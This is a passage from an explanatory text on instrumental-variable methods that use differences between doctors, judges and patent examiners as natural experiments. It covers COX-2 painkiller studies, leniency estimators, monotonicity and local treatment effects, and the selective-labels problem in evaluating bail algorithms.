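Their example is painkillers. Traditional anti-inflammatory drugs such as ibuprofen can cause stomach bleeding. Companies developed COX-2 inhibitors to reduce this risk, and doctors tended to prescribe them to patients who were already prone to stomach trouble. Insurance records contain little information about smoking, alcohol or obesity, which all raise the risk, so comparing patients on the two kinds of drug will tend to understate any protection from COX-2 inhibitors.

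Brookhart and co-authors (2006) studied 37,842 older Americans who had just started taking either COX-2 inhibitors or another kind of painkiller. A regression that adjusted for the recorded differences between patients found only 0.06 fewer stomach complications per 100 patients on COX-2 inhibitors. The researchers then used an instrument, which was the kind of painkiller the same doctor had given to the previous patient starting either one. The estimate became 1.31 fewer per 100.

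Brookhart and Schneeweiss work through a simple version of the calculation. If a doctor's previous such patient had received a COX-2 inhibitor, the next one was 22.8 percentage points more likely to receive one and 0.21 percentage points less likely to be hospitalized with a stomach bleed or ulcer within 60 days. Dividing −0.21 by 0.228 gives −0.92 percentage points, or about one fewer complication per 100 patients treated.

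Hernán and Robins checked the instrument against an earlier randomised trial of the same question. In the trial, COX-2 inhibitors prevented 0.47 complications per 100 arthritis patients over 60 days. For arthritis patients in the observational data, the estimate using the instrument was 1.81 fewer complications per 100, and the unadjusted estimate was 0.10 more. The instrument's estimate was in the right direction but so much too large that the unadjusted estimate was closer to the trial result.

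One possible reason is that doctors who favoured COX-2 inhibitors also prescribed stomach-protecting drugs such as omeprazole. This would violate exclusion and exaggerate the benefit. Dividing by 0.228 multiplies any such error by about 4.4. But the gap could also be due to chance, or to an age difference between the two groups of patients if the drugs' effect depends on age. The data could not rule out any of these explanations.

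Later studies of the same question mostly found an effect in the same direction, but of different sizes. Among 49,711 Medicare patients, an instrumental variable analysis found that celecoxib, one of the COX-2 inhibitors, prevented 1.4 stomach complications per 100 users over 180 days. *COX-2 Selective Nonsteroidal Anti-inflammatory Drugs and Risk of Gastrointestinal Tract Complications* (2013) used the records of 62,933 British patients over 60. Adjusted regression again showed almost no difference, with 0.08 fewer complications per 100 patients within 180 days. Using the doctors' previous prescriptions as the instrument gave an estimate of 0.46 fewer, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 1.07 fewer to 0.15 more, so the British data are compatible with no benefit.

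That interval is about five times as wide as the regression's, so matching the regression's precision would take roughly 25 times as many patients. The ratio is imprecise because it uses only the variation in treatment that comes from doctors' habits, which is sometimes very small. In a German research database, only 3.2% of patients on these painkillers took a COX-2 inhibitor. The doctor-preference instruments reduced most of the recorded differences between the groups, but the estimates were extremely imprecise. An instrument that works in one health system may therefore be of little use in another.

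### Measuring how readily an expert treats

Analysts can't observe a doctor's preference directly, so they infer it from what the doctor prescribed to other patients. The doctor's previous prescription is a crude measure, since even a doctor who rarely uses a drug will sometimes have just prescribed it. Brookhart and Schneeweiss defend it for the COX-2 study because companies were marketing the new drugs aggressively and doctors were debating their safety, so a doctor's preference could change during the study. An average over the whole period would have missed such changes.

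*Triangulating Instrumental Variable, confounder adjustment and difference-in-difference methods for comparative effectiveness research* still uses the provider's previous prescription to compare two newer classes of diabetes drug. Its analysis drops each provider's first patient, because there is no earlier prescription, and allows an initial period for preferences to form.

Using several earlier prescriptions reduces the noise. *Physicians' prescribing preferences were a potential instrument for patients' actual prescriptions*, a study of antidepressants, found that this made the estimates more precise. Similarly, in the German painkiller data, the share of a doctor's previous patients who had received a COX-2 inhibitor was a stronger instrument than the latest prescription alone.

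Greater precision does not correct for an invalid instrument. With one previous prescription as the instrument, the British data showed little difference in heart attacks between the two kinds of painkiller. With 20, they showed 0.74 fewer per 100 patients on COX-2 inhibitors (interval 0.28 to 1.19 fewer). The Medicare analysis had found 0.3 more per 100 on celecoxib. The British paper suggests that drugs within the class might differ in their effect on the heart. Doctors who favoured the drugs may also have differed in other ways, and averaging over 20 prescriptions would not remove that problem.

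Studies of judges and officials usually measure leniency, the share of cases in which a decision-maker grants what is at stake. Researchers can safely calculate this share from all of a judge's cases when each judge has thousands, but not when there are many decision-makers with few cases each, because each case then noticeably affects its own judge's leniency.

If every doctor has only one patient, each doctor's measured treatment rate is either 100% or 0%, depending on whether that patient was treated. Comparing the patients of "lenient" and "strict" doctors is then the same as comparing treated and untreated patients, with all the original confounding. If every doctor has five patients, each patient's own treatment still determines a fifth of their doctor's measured rate, so some of the confounding remains.

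*Leniency Designs* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, Hull and Kolesár, 2026) gives a rule of thumb for how much bias remains. The usual estimator, two-stage least squares, keeps roughly 1/F of the bias of an ordinary regression. The F statistic compares the variation in decision-makers' rates with what chance alone would produce, and it averages about 1 if they don't really differ. If the regression is wrong by 20 points and F is 4, the two-stage least squares estimate is still wrong by about 5 points.

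The remedy is to calculate each judge's leniency from all of that judge's cases except the one being analysed. Leaving out a case is easy when any judge could have received any case, but harder when the analyst needs controls. At the American patent office, for example, each application goes to a specialist unit, and the choice of examiner is effectively random only within a unit at a given time. The analyst therefore has to measure an examiner's leniency relative to that of colleagues who might have received the same application.

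A common procedure calculates each application's leave-one-out rate, then subtracts the unit's average of those rates. That average still depends on the application's own decision, because the decision counts towards the leave-one-out rates of the examiner's other applications. Subtracting the average therefore reintroduces the decision with a minus sign. With many units and years to control for, this can also bias the estimate.

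Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues recommend the unbiased jackknife instrumental variables estimator (UJIVE). When it compares an examiner's rate with the unit's average, it leaves the case's own decision out of both. UJIVE is approximately unbiased even with many examiners and many controls.

They tried it on 32,514 first patent applications from startups, to see whether approval leads a company to file more patents later. Chyn and colleagues compared estimators in a similar way on 91,282 bail cases from Miami, heard by 146 judges, to see whether release before trial affects the chance of conviction. The results, in percentage points with standard errors in brackets, were as follows:

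| Method | Effect of patent approval on filing again | Effect of release on conviction |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary regression | +23.4 (0.6) | −23.2 (0.7) |
| Two-stage least squares, own case included | +23.2 (1.6) | −27.1 (6.6) |
| UJIVE, own case left out | +17.3 (5.5) | −29.3 (10.7) |
| Own court shift left out | not applicable | −43.1 (20.3) |

For patents, two-stage least squares gives almost the same estimate as ordinary regression, with a small standard error. UJIVE gives a smaller estimate with far more uncertainty. Its 95% interval runs from about 7 to 28 points, so it doesn't exclude the regression estimate. A reader who saw only the two-stage least squares result could easily conclude that there was little confounding.

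The last row of the table leaves out the defendant's whole shift, because each judge in Miami takes a whole shift of defendants at a time. People arrested on the same day may have similar backgrounds, for instance because of where the police were patrolling. A defendant's hidden features can then be related to the judge's decisions about others in the same shift, so leaving out only that defendant's case isn't enough. Leaving out the shift gives the largest estimate, but its 95% interval runs from −83 to −3 points, so the direction is fairly clear but the size is uncertain.

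Chyn and colleagues advise against discarding results when the first-stage F-statistic is below 10, as many researchers do. When they simulated judges who barely differed, about half of the confidence intervals from results that passed this test missed the true effect. With a leave-one-out measure and no such screening, the intervals missed it no more often than they should.

### When patients choose, and when doctors differ in other ways

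Patients often choose their doctor, or are referred to one because of their illness. In the COX-2 data, patients at higher risk of stomach trouble may have sought out doctors who favoured the new drugs. Specialists who favoured those drugs may also have seen sicker patients. Either would violate independence and make the drugs look worse than they are.

Brookhart and Schneeweiss derive a formula for the resulting error. If a hidden risk factor doesn't change how well the drug works, the bias in the ratio is

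(effect of the factor on risk) × (difference in its frequency between the two groups of doctors' patients) / (difference in treatment rates).

Suppose a history of ulcers adds two complications per 100 patients and is three percentage points more common among patients whose doctor last prescribed a COX-2 inhibitor. The bias is then 2 × 0.03 / 0.228, or about 0.26 complications per 100. If the true benefit were 1.2 fewer complications per 100, the estimate would understate it by more than a fifth.

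The same factor also biases a direct comparison of treated and untreated patients, but that bias isn't divided by 0.228. The instrument therefore has the smaller bias only if the factor's imbalance between the two groups of doctors' patients is less than 23% of its imbalance between treated and untreated patients. An instrument that removes three-quarters of the imbalance is still more biased than the direct comparison, because 25% remains.

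Walker and colleagues warn that doctors who prefer one drug may also differ more broadly in the care they give. Chyn and colleagues note that the same problem arises when an official makes several decisions about one person. For example, if bail judges also appoint public defenders, the ratio can include the lawyers' effect as if it were an effect of release.

The estimate is still valid if judges' other habits are unrelated to how readily they release defendants. Researchers can also treat each type of decision as a separate treatment and estimate the effects together. This works if each type of decision has the same effect on everyone and judges vary enough in how they make each one. If the effects vary from person to person, this method requires assumptions about how judges decide that are hard to defend in most courts.

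Long sequences of decisions make exclusion even harder to satisfy. The COX-2 study compared patients by their first prescription, whether or not they stayed on the drug. Hernán and Robins note that standard instrumental methods work poorly for treatments that change over time. If one intensive-care doctor manages a patient's whole stay, that doctor's tendencies affect every drug adjustment, so comparing doctors can't isolate the effect of any one adjustment.

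### Checking the conditions

No test can establish independence or exclusion, but some can expose a failure. To check random assignment, analysts use the balance test from randomised trials, which examines whether the recorded features of a case predict which decision-maker received it. In Miami, defendants' age, sex, race, charges and criminal history strongly predicted whether they were released, but together these features did not significantly predict how lenient their judge was. In the patent data, only one of eight features differed significantly with examiners' leniency at the 5% level, and none did at the 1% level.

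Patient groups were less evenly balanced in the COX-2 data. When Brookhart and Schneeweiss grouped patients by the doctor's previous prescription instead of the drug received, the differences between groups were much smaller, but the previous prescription was still weakly associated with several risk factors. Even a perfect result would cover only the information in the log, and instruments are used because some information is hidden. The test is most convincing when the recorded features include good predictors of the outcome.

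Exclusion is harder to check. One approach is to look for other things the decision-maker might affect. For instance, a patent examiner who approves more applications might also work faster, and a faster decision could help a startup whether or not the patent is granted. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues suggest running the same analysis with the speed of review as the outcome.

Another test compares decision-makers who are equally lenient. If two judges release the same share of comparable defendants and agree on who most deserves release, they would release the same people. If the judges also affect convictions only through release, their defendants should have the same conviction rate, apart from chance. In Miami, conviction rates varied so much between judges with similar release rates that Chyn and colleagues rejected these assumptions at the 1% level.

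The test can't show which assumption failed. The judges may have disagreed about whom to release, or they may have influenced convictions in some other way. Chyn and colleagues argue that the estimate can still be meaningful under weaker versions of both assumptions. They found no evidence against the weaker assumption about whom judges release. But they had no data on the judges' other decisions, so they couldn't check whether those were correlated with leniency. The estimate of −43 points therefore depends partly on an untested assumption about what else bail judges do.

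### What the log must hold

This is possible only if the log identifies who made each decision, either by name or by a code that stays the same from case to case. The COX-2 researchers used the prescribing doctors' licence numbers. They also needed the order of the prescriptions, but the insurance claims had dates and no times, so they put each doctor's same-day prescriptions in random order.

An analyst also needs to know, from the log or from someone who knows the institution, how each case reached its decision-maker and who else might have received it. Some units at the patent office assign applications by the last digit of the serial number, and others give the next application in the queue to the first free examiner. Researchers learned this partly by interviewing examiners. In Miami, a single judge handled weekday bail hearings while a changing group took turns at weekends, so Chyn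 and colleagues used only the weekend cases. They compared judges within the same court, year and day of the week. Without those details, they could not have told a lenient judge from one who happened to sit on days with easier cases.

Each decision-maker needs enough cases for a reasonable estimate of their leniency. The Miami analysis required at least 200 hearings per judge, and minimums between 50 and 300 gave estimates from −42 to −49 points. If cases arrive in batches or shifts, the log must show which cases came together.

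The checks require the log to include the decision-maker's other decisions about the same person, and facts about the case from before the decision-maker could influence them. A diagnosis the doctor added later is unsuitable because it partly reflects the doctor's own habits. Age, earlier admissions and the condition recorded on arrival are safer.

Many of these details do not help predict what an expert will do with the next patient, so a developer training a model to imitate experts may see no reason to keep them. A hospital that removes clinicians' names before sharing its records can still preserve the comparison by replacing each name with a permanent code and keeping the rota.

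## Which cases does the estimate describe?

On the hypothetical ward, comparing clinicians A and B gave a treatment effect of 20 percentage points, and comparing B and C gave zero. Comparing A and C gives 10, because C treats 60 more patients in every hundred than A does, and six more recover. The true average effect across all 300 patients is 12. The three estimates differ because each describes a different group of patients. The rota is sound and none of the calculations is wrong.

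### Four types of patient

Labrecque and Swanson (2018), in *Understanding the Assumptions Underlying Instrumental Variable Analyses*, sort people into four types by how an instrument affects their treatment. Suppose the instrument is which of two experts a patient sees, and one expert treats more readily than the other. Always-takers would get the treatment from either expert, and never-takers from neither. Compliers would get it only from the expert who treats more, and defiers only from the one who treats less. A patient's type depends on which experts the analyst compares. The 30 patients in the ward's second group are compliers for A and B but always-takers for B and C.

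Always-takers and never-takers receive the same decision from both experts. If exclusion holds, these patients also have the same outcomes either way, so they drop out when the analyst subtracts one expert's results from the other's. Compliers and defiers remain:

difference in outcomes = c × (effect on compliers) − d × (effect on defiers)

difference in treatment rates = c − d

Here c and d are the shares of compliers and defiers. The defiers have a minus sign because they lose treatment when moved to the expert who treats more. Monotonicity is the assumption that d is zero. Under this assumption, dividing the first line by the second gives the average effect on compliers. The economists Guido Imbens and Joshua Angrist proved this in 1994 and called that effect the local average treatment effect. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues explain that Imbens and Angrist chose "local" to stress that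 the estimate contains no information about people whose treatment would be the same with either expert.

We can't tell from the log how much treatment helps the ward's 20 neediest patients, because all three clinicians treat them. Of the 20, 12 recover. In the hidden table, only four would have recovered untreated, so treatment raises this group's recovery rate by 40 percentage points. The log would be the same if all 12 would have recovered anyway, but then the effect on this group would be zero and the average effect across the ward would be 4 points instead of 12.

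The log contains more information about the compliers, the 30 patients whom B treats and A does not. Without treatment, 57 of A's patients recover, compared with 42 of B's. The 15 extra are compliers, so half of the compliers recover untreated. The same subtraction among treated patients gives 33 − 12 = 21, so 70% of compliers recover when treated. Of the 50 never-takers, whom neither A nor B treats, 42 (84%) recover. Labrecque and Swanson recommend this kind of comparison as a check. When compliers and never-takers fare so differently without treatment, an analyst has reason to doubt that the treatment would affect them equally.

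### From pairs of experts to a curve

With more than two experts, every pair has its own compliers. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues show that the usual estimate is a weighted average of the pairwise effects, in which a pair counts in proportion to the square of the difference between its treatment rates. On the ward, this gives

(0.09 × 20 + 0.09 × 0 + 0.36 × 10) / 0.54 = 10 points.

The weights also depend on how many patients each clinician sees. If A saw half of all patients, and B and C a quarter each, the estimate would be 10.9 points, although no patient would respond to treatment any differently.

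The separate comparisons contain more information than their average. To use it, economists estimate the marginal treatment effect, which Björklund and Moffitt introduced in 1987 and Heckman and Vytlacil later generalised, as Sigstad (2024) recounts in *Marginal Treatment Effects and Monotonicity*. Rank all patients from most to least suitable for treatment, and give each a position u between 0 and 1. If the experts agree on this ranking, an expert who treats a share p of patients treats everyone up to position p. The marginal treatment effect at p is

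MTE(p) = E[Y(1) − Y(0) | u = p],

the average effect on patients whom this expert only just decides to treat. If many experts have closely spaced treatment rates, an analyst can plot their patients' average outcomes against those rates. The slope of the curve at p is the marginal effect there.

Three clinicians provide only two stretches of the curve:

| Patients in each hundred, by need | True effect (points) | Comparison that reveals it |
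|---|---|---|
| First 20 | +40 | none |
| Next 30 | +20 | A with B |
| Next 30 | 0 | B with C |
| Last 20 | −10 | none |

Even these two stretches show that C could adopt B's threshold, and treat 30 fewer patients in every hundred, without losing any recoveries on average. An analyst who reported only the overall estimate of 10 points would miss this.

Averaging the marginal effects over every position from 0 to 1 would give the average effect for the whole population. But Chyn and colleagues warn that this requires experts whose treatment rates range from 0% to 100%. Otherwise the analyst is extrapolating. On the ward, where rates run from 20% to 80%, a straight line through the two known effects would predict a gain of 37 points for the neediest group and a loss of 17 for the least needy. The overall average would then be 10 points. This is close to the true 12 only because effects on this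 invented ward happen to fall steadily as need falls, a pattern that no comparison between the clinicians could confirm.

### When experts rank patients differently

The ward has no defiers because A, B and C agree on who needs treatment most. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues cite Vytlacil's proof that monotonicity is equivalent to this kind of agreement, in which all experts rank cases in the same order and differ only in the cutoff they use.

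Chyn and colleagues show what this requires of bail judges. In their model, a judge detains a defendant if the probability of misconduct exceeds the threshold

b / (a + b + c),

where a is the cost the judge attaches to releasing someone who then misbehaves, b the cost of detaining someone who would have behaved, and c the benefit of detaining someone who would have misbehaved. Judges who worry more about needless detention have a larger b and therefore a higher threshold. If all judges have the same information and interpret it equally well, they assign each defendant the same probability, and monotonicity holds whatever their values. If one judge learns something in the hearing that another would miss, their rankings can differ.

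Rankings can also differ when a decision involves several criteria, a problem that Imbens and Angrist raised in 1994. Patent examiners, for example, consider whether an invention is useful, new and non-obvious, and one examiner may weight these criteria differently from another.

Swanson and Hernán (2014), in *Think Globally, Act Globally*, describe a clinic with two doctors. The first usually prescribes a certain treatment but makes an exception for patients with diabetes, because of a known risk. The second usually doesn't prescribe it but makes an exception for physically active patients, who may benefit more. If 20% of patients have diabetes and 30% are active, independently of each other, the clinic has the following mix:

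| Patient | First doctor | Second doctor | Type | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither diabetic nor active | treats | does not treat | complier | 56% |
| Active only | treats | treats | always-taker | 24% |
| Diabetic only | does not treat | does not treat | never-taker | 14% |
| Diabetic and active | does not treat | treats | defier | 6% |

Each doctor has a sensible policy, yet patients who are both diabetic and active are defiers. An analyst would observe only that the first doctor treats 80% of patients and the second 30%. The 50-point difference is the 56% who are compliers minus the 6% who are defiers, but the analyst would see the same difference if 50% were compliers and none were defiers.

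Defiers can reverse the sign of the estimate. Suppose 30% of patients are compliers, whose chance of recovery rises by 10 percentage points with treatment, and 10% are defiers, whose chance rises by 40. Moving 100 patients from the stricter expert to the more lenient one adds three recoveries among the compliers and removes four among the defiers. The number of treatments rises by 20, so the estimated effect is −1/20, or −5 points, even though the treatment helps everyone. *Instrumental Variable Estimation When Compliance is not Deterministic* (2014) credits Imbens and Angrist with discovering this problem. It also shows that when the treatment's effect has the same sign for everyone, a probabilistic version of monotonicity is enough to get the sign right. This helps when experts are inconsistent, because a doctor who might decide differently on another afternoon has no fixed response to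 each patient.

In *Monotonicity Violations for Ill-Defined Preference-Based Instruments*, Swanson, Miller and colleagues (2014) surveyed 53 physicians to see how often doctors' preferences violate monotonicity. The physicians reported their prescribing preferences and said how they would treat hypothetical patients who were candidates for antipsychotic drugs. Because every physician considered the same patients, the researchers could compare different physicians' decisions for each patient, which an ordinary log never allows. When they measured preference by common proxies, such as what the physician had given the previous patient, they found some violation for nearly all the hypothetical patients. These were stated plans for imaginary patients, so actual prescribing may differ. The result also describes how widespread violations are, and widespread violations need not distort an estimate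 much if they are small.

The survey also found that patients did not fit neatly into the four types. A patient's type is clear when there are only two doctors, but Swanson and Hernán point out that with dozens, the types are well defined only if all doctors with the same level of preference would treat a given patient the same way. Otherwise, a patient may be a complier if she sees one keen prescriber and a never-taker if she sees another.

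A doctor's previous prescription is also a problem as an instrument because it reflects the doctor's preference but does not cause the next prescription. Swanson and Hernán (2017) show that whether the estimate has its usual meaning as a local effect depends critically on whether the instrument causes the change in treatment. If the doctor's preference is a matter of degree but the analyst uses a yes-or-no proxy, the result is a weighted average over many patients, with weights that mean little for any practical decision. Therefore, even if every other condition held, the earlier estimates of about one fewer stomach complication per 100 users of COX-2 inhibitors would not describe a clearly defined group of patients.

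### Radiologists who diagnose more and miss more

Experts who apply the same criterion can rank cases differently if some judge it more accurately than others. Chan, Gentzkow and Yu (2022) studied radiologists who diagnose pneumonia from X-rays. The radiologists who more often falsely diagnosed pneumonia also more often missed real cases, as Mungan (2026) explains in *Symmetry, presumptions, and the judges design*. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues report that differences in skill accounted for about 40% of the variation in how readily the radiologists diagnosed pneumonia.

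A hypothetical example with two radiologists shows why this is incompatible with monotonicity. Of every 100 patients, 10 have pneumonia. The more skilled radiologist diagnoses it in 12 patients, nine of whom have it. The less skilled one diagnoses it in 20, of whom only seven have it. If the second radiologist diagnosed everyone the first did, plus eight more, the second would catch at least the same nine cases. Since the second catches only seven, at least two patients with pneumonia must be defiers, whom only the first radiologist would diagnose.

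Suppose that diagnosis and the treatment that follows raise a sick patient's chance of recovery by 40 percentage points and do nothing for a healthy patient. The second radiologist makes eight more diagnoses per hundred patients but identifies two fewer sick people, so 0.8 fewer patients recover. The estimated effect of a diagnosis is −0.8/8, or −10 percentage points. Diagnosis looks harmful because the radiologist who diagnoses more is worse at identifying sick patients. Chyn and colleagues note that Chan and his co-authors found similar misleading estimates in their own data.

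### A weaker assumption, and ways to test it

Strict monotonicity is demanding, so researchers have looked for weaker conditions under which the estimate still makes sense. *Judging Judge Fixed Effects* (Frandsen, Lefgren and Leslie, 2023) proposes one, now known as average monotonicity. For each case, the experts who would treat it must have an average treatment rate at least as high as that of the experts who would not. Suppose four doctors with equal caseloads treat 20%, 40%, 60% and 80% of patients, and only the second and fourth would treat a particular patient. She is a defier in a comparison of the second and third doctors. But the doctors who would treat her have an average rate of 60%, and the others 40%, so she satisfies the weaker condition and has a positive weight in the overall estimate.

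If this holds for every case, the estimate is a weighted average of individual effects with no negative weights, so it can't be negative when everyone benefits. But the analyst can't rely on the marginal curve, because a comparison of two neighbouring experts may still include defiers. Sigstad finds that the curve has no meaningful interpretation when strict monotonicity fails, although some averages calculated from it are fairly robust to violations.

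De Chaisemartin's alternative, which Chyn and colleagues also review, allows defiers if they can be matched with an equal number of compliers who have the same average effect. The two groups then cancel out, and the estimate describes the remaining compliers. The example that gave −5 points fails this test because, if nobody is harmed and all compliers together gain an average of 10 points, a third of them cannot gain an average of 40.

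According to Mungan, the radiologists violated even average monotonicity. Mungan also shows mathematically that the problem can arise among ordinary judges who differ in accuracy. Suppose 70% of defendants would misbehave if released and 30% would not. One judge misjudges 10% of each group, and another misjudges 30% of each. Of every 100 defendants, the more accurate judge detains 66 (63 who would misbehave and three who would not), and the other detains 58 (49 and nine). The judge who detains more people is therefore less likely to detain a harmless defendant. This result depends on judges receiving equally clear evidence about both groups and having no strong presumption either way. If judges differ widely in how much evidence they need to overcome a presumption such as innocence, those differences may outweigh differences in accuracy, and average monotonicity can hold.

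Analysts can test for some violations. The method that gave the compliers' recovery rates also gives their other features, such as their ages. If B treats 30 more patients per hundred than A, including 12 more over 65, then 40% of the compliers are over 65. But if B treated 30 more patients overall and five fewer over 65, the share would be −17%, which is impossible, so some assumption must be wrong. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues extend this check to many experts. In their data on startups' patent applications, average monotonicity appeared to hold, and the compliers resembled the other applicants in their recorded features.

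Coulibaly, Hsu and colleagues (2025), in *A Sharp Test for the Judge Leniency Design*, derive a stricter joint test of random assignment, exclusion and monotonicity. Compared with an expert who treats less, an expert who treats more must have at least as large a share of all cases that are treated and have a given outcome, and no larger a share that are untreated and have that outcome. The ward passes, because the number of treated patients who recover rises from 12 for A to 33 for B and 57 for C, while the number of untreated patients who recover falls from 57 to 42 to 18. Coulibaly and colleagues prove that no test can extract more evidence against the three assumptions from the same data.

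Passing the test doesn't establish monotonicity. In the example with an estimate of −5 points, suppose the compliers have a 60% chance of recovery with treatment and 50% without, while the defiers have 90% and 50%. All the required inequalities hold, so the estimate would pass the test despite having the wrong sign. Only outside evidence could reveal the problem, such as a survey or a record of several experts judging the same case.

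Courts produce such records when several judges vote on one case. Sigstad's *Monotonicity among Judges* used these panels to look for violations directly. According to Mungan, about 4% to 11% of the cases may violate average monotonicity. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues report that strict monotonicity often failed too, but not badly enough to bias the estimates substantially. This is the best evidence in favour of judge studies, but it relies on hypothetical treatment effects and assumes that judges vote on a panel much as they would decide alone. The panels heard criminal cases, where a shared presumption of innocence may make violations less harmful than among doctors.

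### Is an effect on compliers enough to act on?

Researchers disagree about whether the local effect is worth estimating. Swanson and Hernán, who criticise Imbens's position, report that he accepts the local effect is usually a second choice, but defends it because it can be estimated under weaker assumptions than an effect for the whole population. He compares it to a trial that enrols only men, which is still informative even if doctors would have preferred to include everyone. His 2010 reply to the economist Angus Deaton and others is titled "Better LATE than nothing", where LATE is the usual abbreviation for the local effect.

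Deaton had compared the practice to a drunk who stays near the lamp post and declares that whatever he finds in its light is what he was looking for. Swanson and Hernán object more specifically to the comparison with an all-male trial. Doctors can use that trial's results to treat men because they know which patients are men, but nobody knows which patients are compliers. Researchers who instead want to apply the local effect to everyone have to assume that the effect is similar in other people, but they usually chose to estimate the local effect because they doubted that assumption. Swanson and Hernán also reject the argument that compliers matter most because only their treatment can change. A different instrument would have different compliers, so there is no fixed group of people whose treatment can change.

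They would rather aim for the average effect in the whole population, even if the data yield only a range. The difference can matter, as it did in a trial that encouraged doctors to vaccinate patients against influenza. The local estimate was a 12-percentage-point reduction in hospitalisations. When Swanson and Hernán assumed plausible limits on outcomes among the always-takers and never-takers, the estimated effect of vaccinating everyone was between a reduction of 7 points and an increase of 2.

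An analyst can partly answer the objection by estimating how many compliers there are and describing their recorded features, provided the instrument causes the treatment to change and monotonicity holds. But cases with similar recorded features may respond differently to treatment, particularly when experts decide using hidden information. In his Nobel lecture, which Mungan quotes, Imbens himself called monotonicity "not so plausible" in studies of judges' leniency.

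How much the objection matters depends on the decision. If the hospital is deciding whether to ask A to adopt B's threshold, it needs the effect on the patients between the two thresholds, which is the local effect of 20 points. The hospital doesn't have to know who these patients are, because A can recognise them at the bedside. If the hospital is considering withdrawing the treatment altogether, the neediest 20 patients in each hundred matter most, and comparing the clinicians provides no information about them. Chyn and colleagues make the same point about abolishing imprisonment, a reform that would affect many people whom every judge now imprisons.

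An AI system that had only the ward's log would be in a worse position than A, because the log omits need. The system could not identify the patients between A's threshold and B's, even if its developers knew that treating them would raise their recovery rate by 20 points.

### Treatments that change over time

The local effect is even harder to define when doctors revise a treatment repeatedly, because a patient can be a complier at one visit and a never-taker at the next. One decision and two kinds of doctor give four types of patient. Three decisions give 4 × 16 × 256 = 16,384 types if each decision can depend on all the kinds of doctor the patient has seen so far. Patients who follow their doctors' preferences throughout may be rare. If 30% are compliers at each of three decisions, independently, only 2.7% are compliers at all three.

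*Instrumental variable approaches for estimating time-varying treatment effects in comparative effectiveness research* (Tompsett, Vansteelandt and colleagues, 2025) avoids this problem by estimating an average effect for the whole study population, which requires different assumptions. The researchers studied 1,952 American patients with rheumatoid arthritis who had started a biologic, a type of drug for people whom conventional treatment no longer helps. They asked whether 18 months on one biologic, adalimumab, gave patients a better quality of life than 18 months on other biologics. The instrument was the doctor's current preference, measured every six months by whether adalimumab made up an unusually large share of the doctor's biologic prescriptions.

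Their preferred method, g-estimation, starts with trial values for the effect of adalimumab in each of three periods. It subtracts these effects from the outcomes of patients who took the drug, which leaves an estimate of each patient's outcome without it. If the instrument is valid, these estimated outcomes should be unrelated to the doctor's preference in each period, given the patient's earlier treatment and the doctor's earlier preferences. The method finds the effects for which this is true and adds them up.

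Tompsett and colleagues interpret the sum as an average for everyone by assuming that the drug's average effect in each period is the same for patients who took it and patients who did not. Economists turned to the local effect largely to avoid assumptions like this. The assumption fails if doctors can tell who will benefit most from adalimumab and prescribe accordingly.

The researchers measured the outcome in quality-adjusted life years, where 1.5 is 18 months in full health. G-estimation gave an estimated gain of 0.028, or about ten days in full health, with a 95% interval from a loss of 0.003 to a gain of 0.059. A second method reweights patients by how strongly their doctor's preference affected their treatment, and assumes that the strength of this influence doesn't depend on hidden facts about the patient. It gave an estimated loss of 0.138, with an interval from a loss of 0.641 to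 a gain of 0.186. Capping the extreme weights reduced the estimated loss to 0.041, but the interval still included zero.

The second method is so imprecise because it divides by the influence of the doctor's preference at every step, which gives enormous results when that influence is close to zero. In simulations, it worked well only when preference and treatment were strongly correlated. G-estimation worked with much weaker instruments unless the sample was also small. Both methods are affected by a problem in the arthritis data: the doctor's preference became less closely related to treatment over time. Only about 10% of patients had a doctor whose measured preference changed from one period to the next, so the later periods added little new variation. The researchers also had to leave out 60% of patients because the registry lacked information on their doctors.

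## What did differences between bail judges show about algorithms?

Bail is a simpler decision than an 18-month course of arthritis treatment. Soon after an arrest in the United States, a judge decides whether the defendant will wait for trial at home or in jail. By law, the judge must base this decision on whether the defendant, if released, would be likely to fail to appear in court or, in most places, commit another crime. Courts have recorded millions of these decisions, and often assign judges by some form of rota, so researchers have used the records to study whether an algorithm could choose better than the judges whose decisions it learned from.

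### Outcomes that only release reveals

A court's records show whether a released defendant came back for trial, but not whether a detained defendant would have. *The Selective Labels Problem* (Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2017) calls such records selectively labelled. A label is the outcome that a model learns to predict, and the judge's decision determines which cases have one. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) points out that this happens wherever an organisation screens people in or out. A bank, for instance, never learns whether the applicants it rejected would have repaid their loans.

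Bail decisions leave fewer outcomes unknown than the hypothetical ward, where every patient had one. A defendant in jail can't skip court, so the outcome under detention is known for everyone, and the outcome under release is missing only for people whom judges detained. An analyst can therefore work out exactly what would have happened if a court had jailed more defendants, but working out what would have happened if it had released more requires outcomes that nobody observed.

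The usual measures of a model's accuracy don't solve this problem, because they compare predictions with outcomes among released defendants, while a court needs to know whether the model ranks defendants by risk better than judges do. Even a very accurate model could not improve on judges who already ranked everyone perfectly, whereas a weak model would help if judges released people at random.

### Contraction

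Lakkaraju and co-authors proposed a method called contraction, which compares an algorithm with judges without guessing any missing outcomes. Suppose a rota gives two judges comparable defendants. The lenient judge releases 90 of every 100, and the strict judge releases 80. The analyst then takes these steps:

1. Train a model on other released defendants to predict failure to appear from what is on record.
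2. Take 100 of the lenient judge's cases and leave the 10 detained defendants in jail. The outcomes of the other 90 are all known.
3. Rank those 90 by predicted risk and detain the riskiest 10 on paper, which leaves 80 released.
4. Count how many of the 80 failed to appear.

Suppose 15 of the 90 released defendants failed to appear, and five of those 15 were among the 10 with the highest predicted risk. Detaining those 10 would leave 80 releases and 10 failures. If 12 of the strict judge's 80 releases failed to appear, the algorithm has done better at the same release rate.

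The analyst can repeat this for any release rate up to 90%, because a higher rate would mean releasing people the lenient judge jailed. The method evaluates the judge and algorithm together. The lenient judge chose the first 10 people to detain, perhaps because of something in the courtroom that isn't in the log, and an algorithm working alone might have released some of them.

The comparison requires independence and exclusion. It does not require monotonicity, because it compares only the total number of failures. *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023) calls contraction a heuristic and formally treats the judge as an instrument.

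### What New York's stricter judges did

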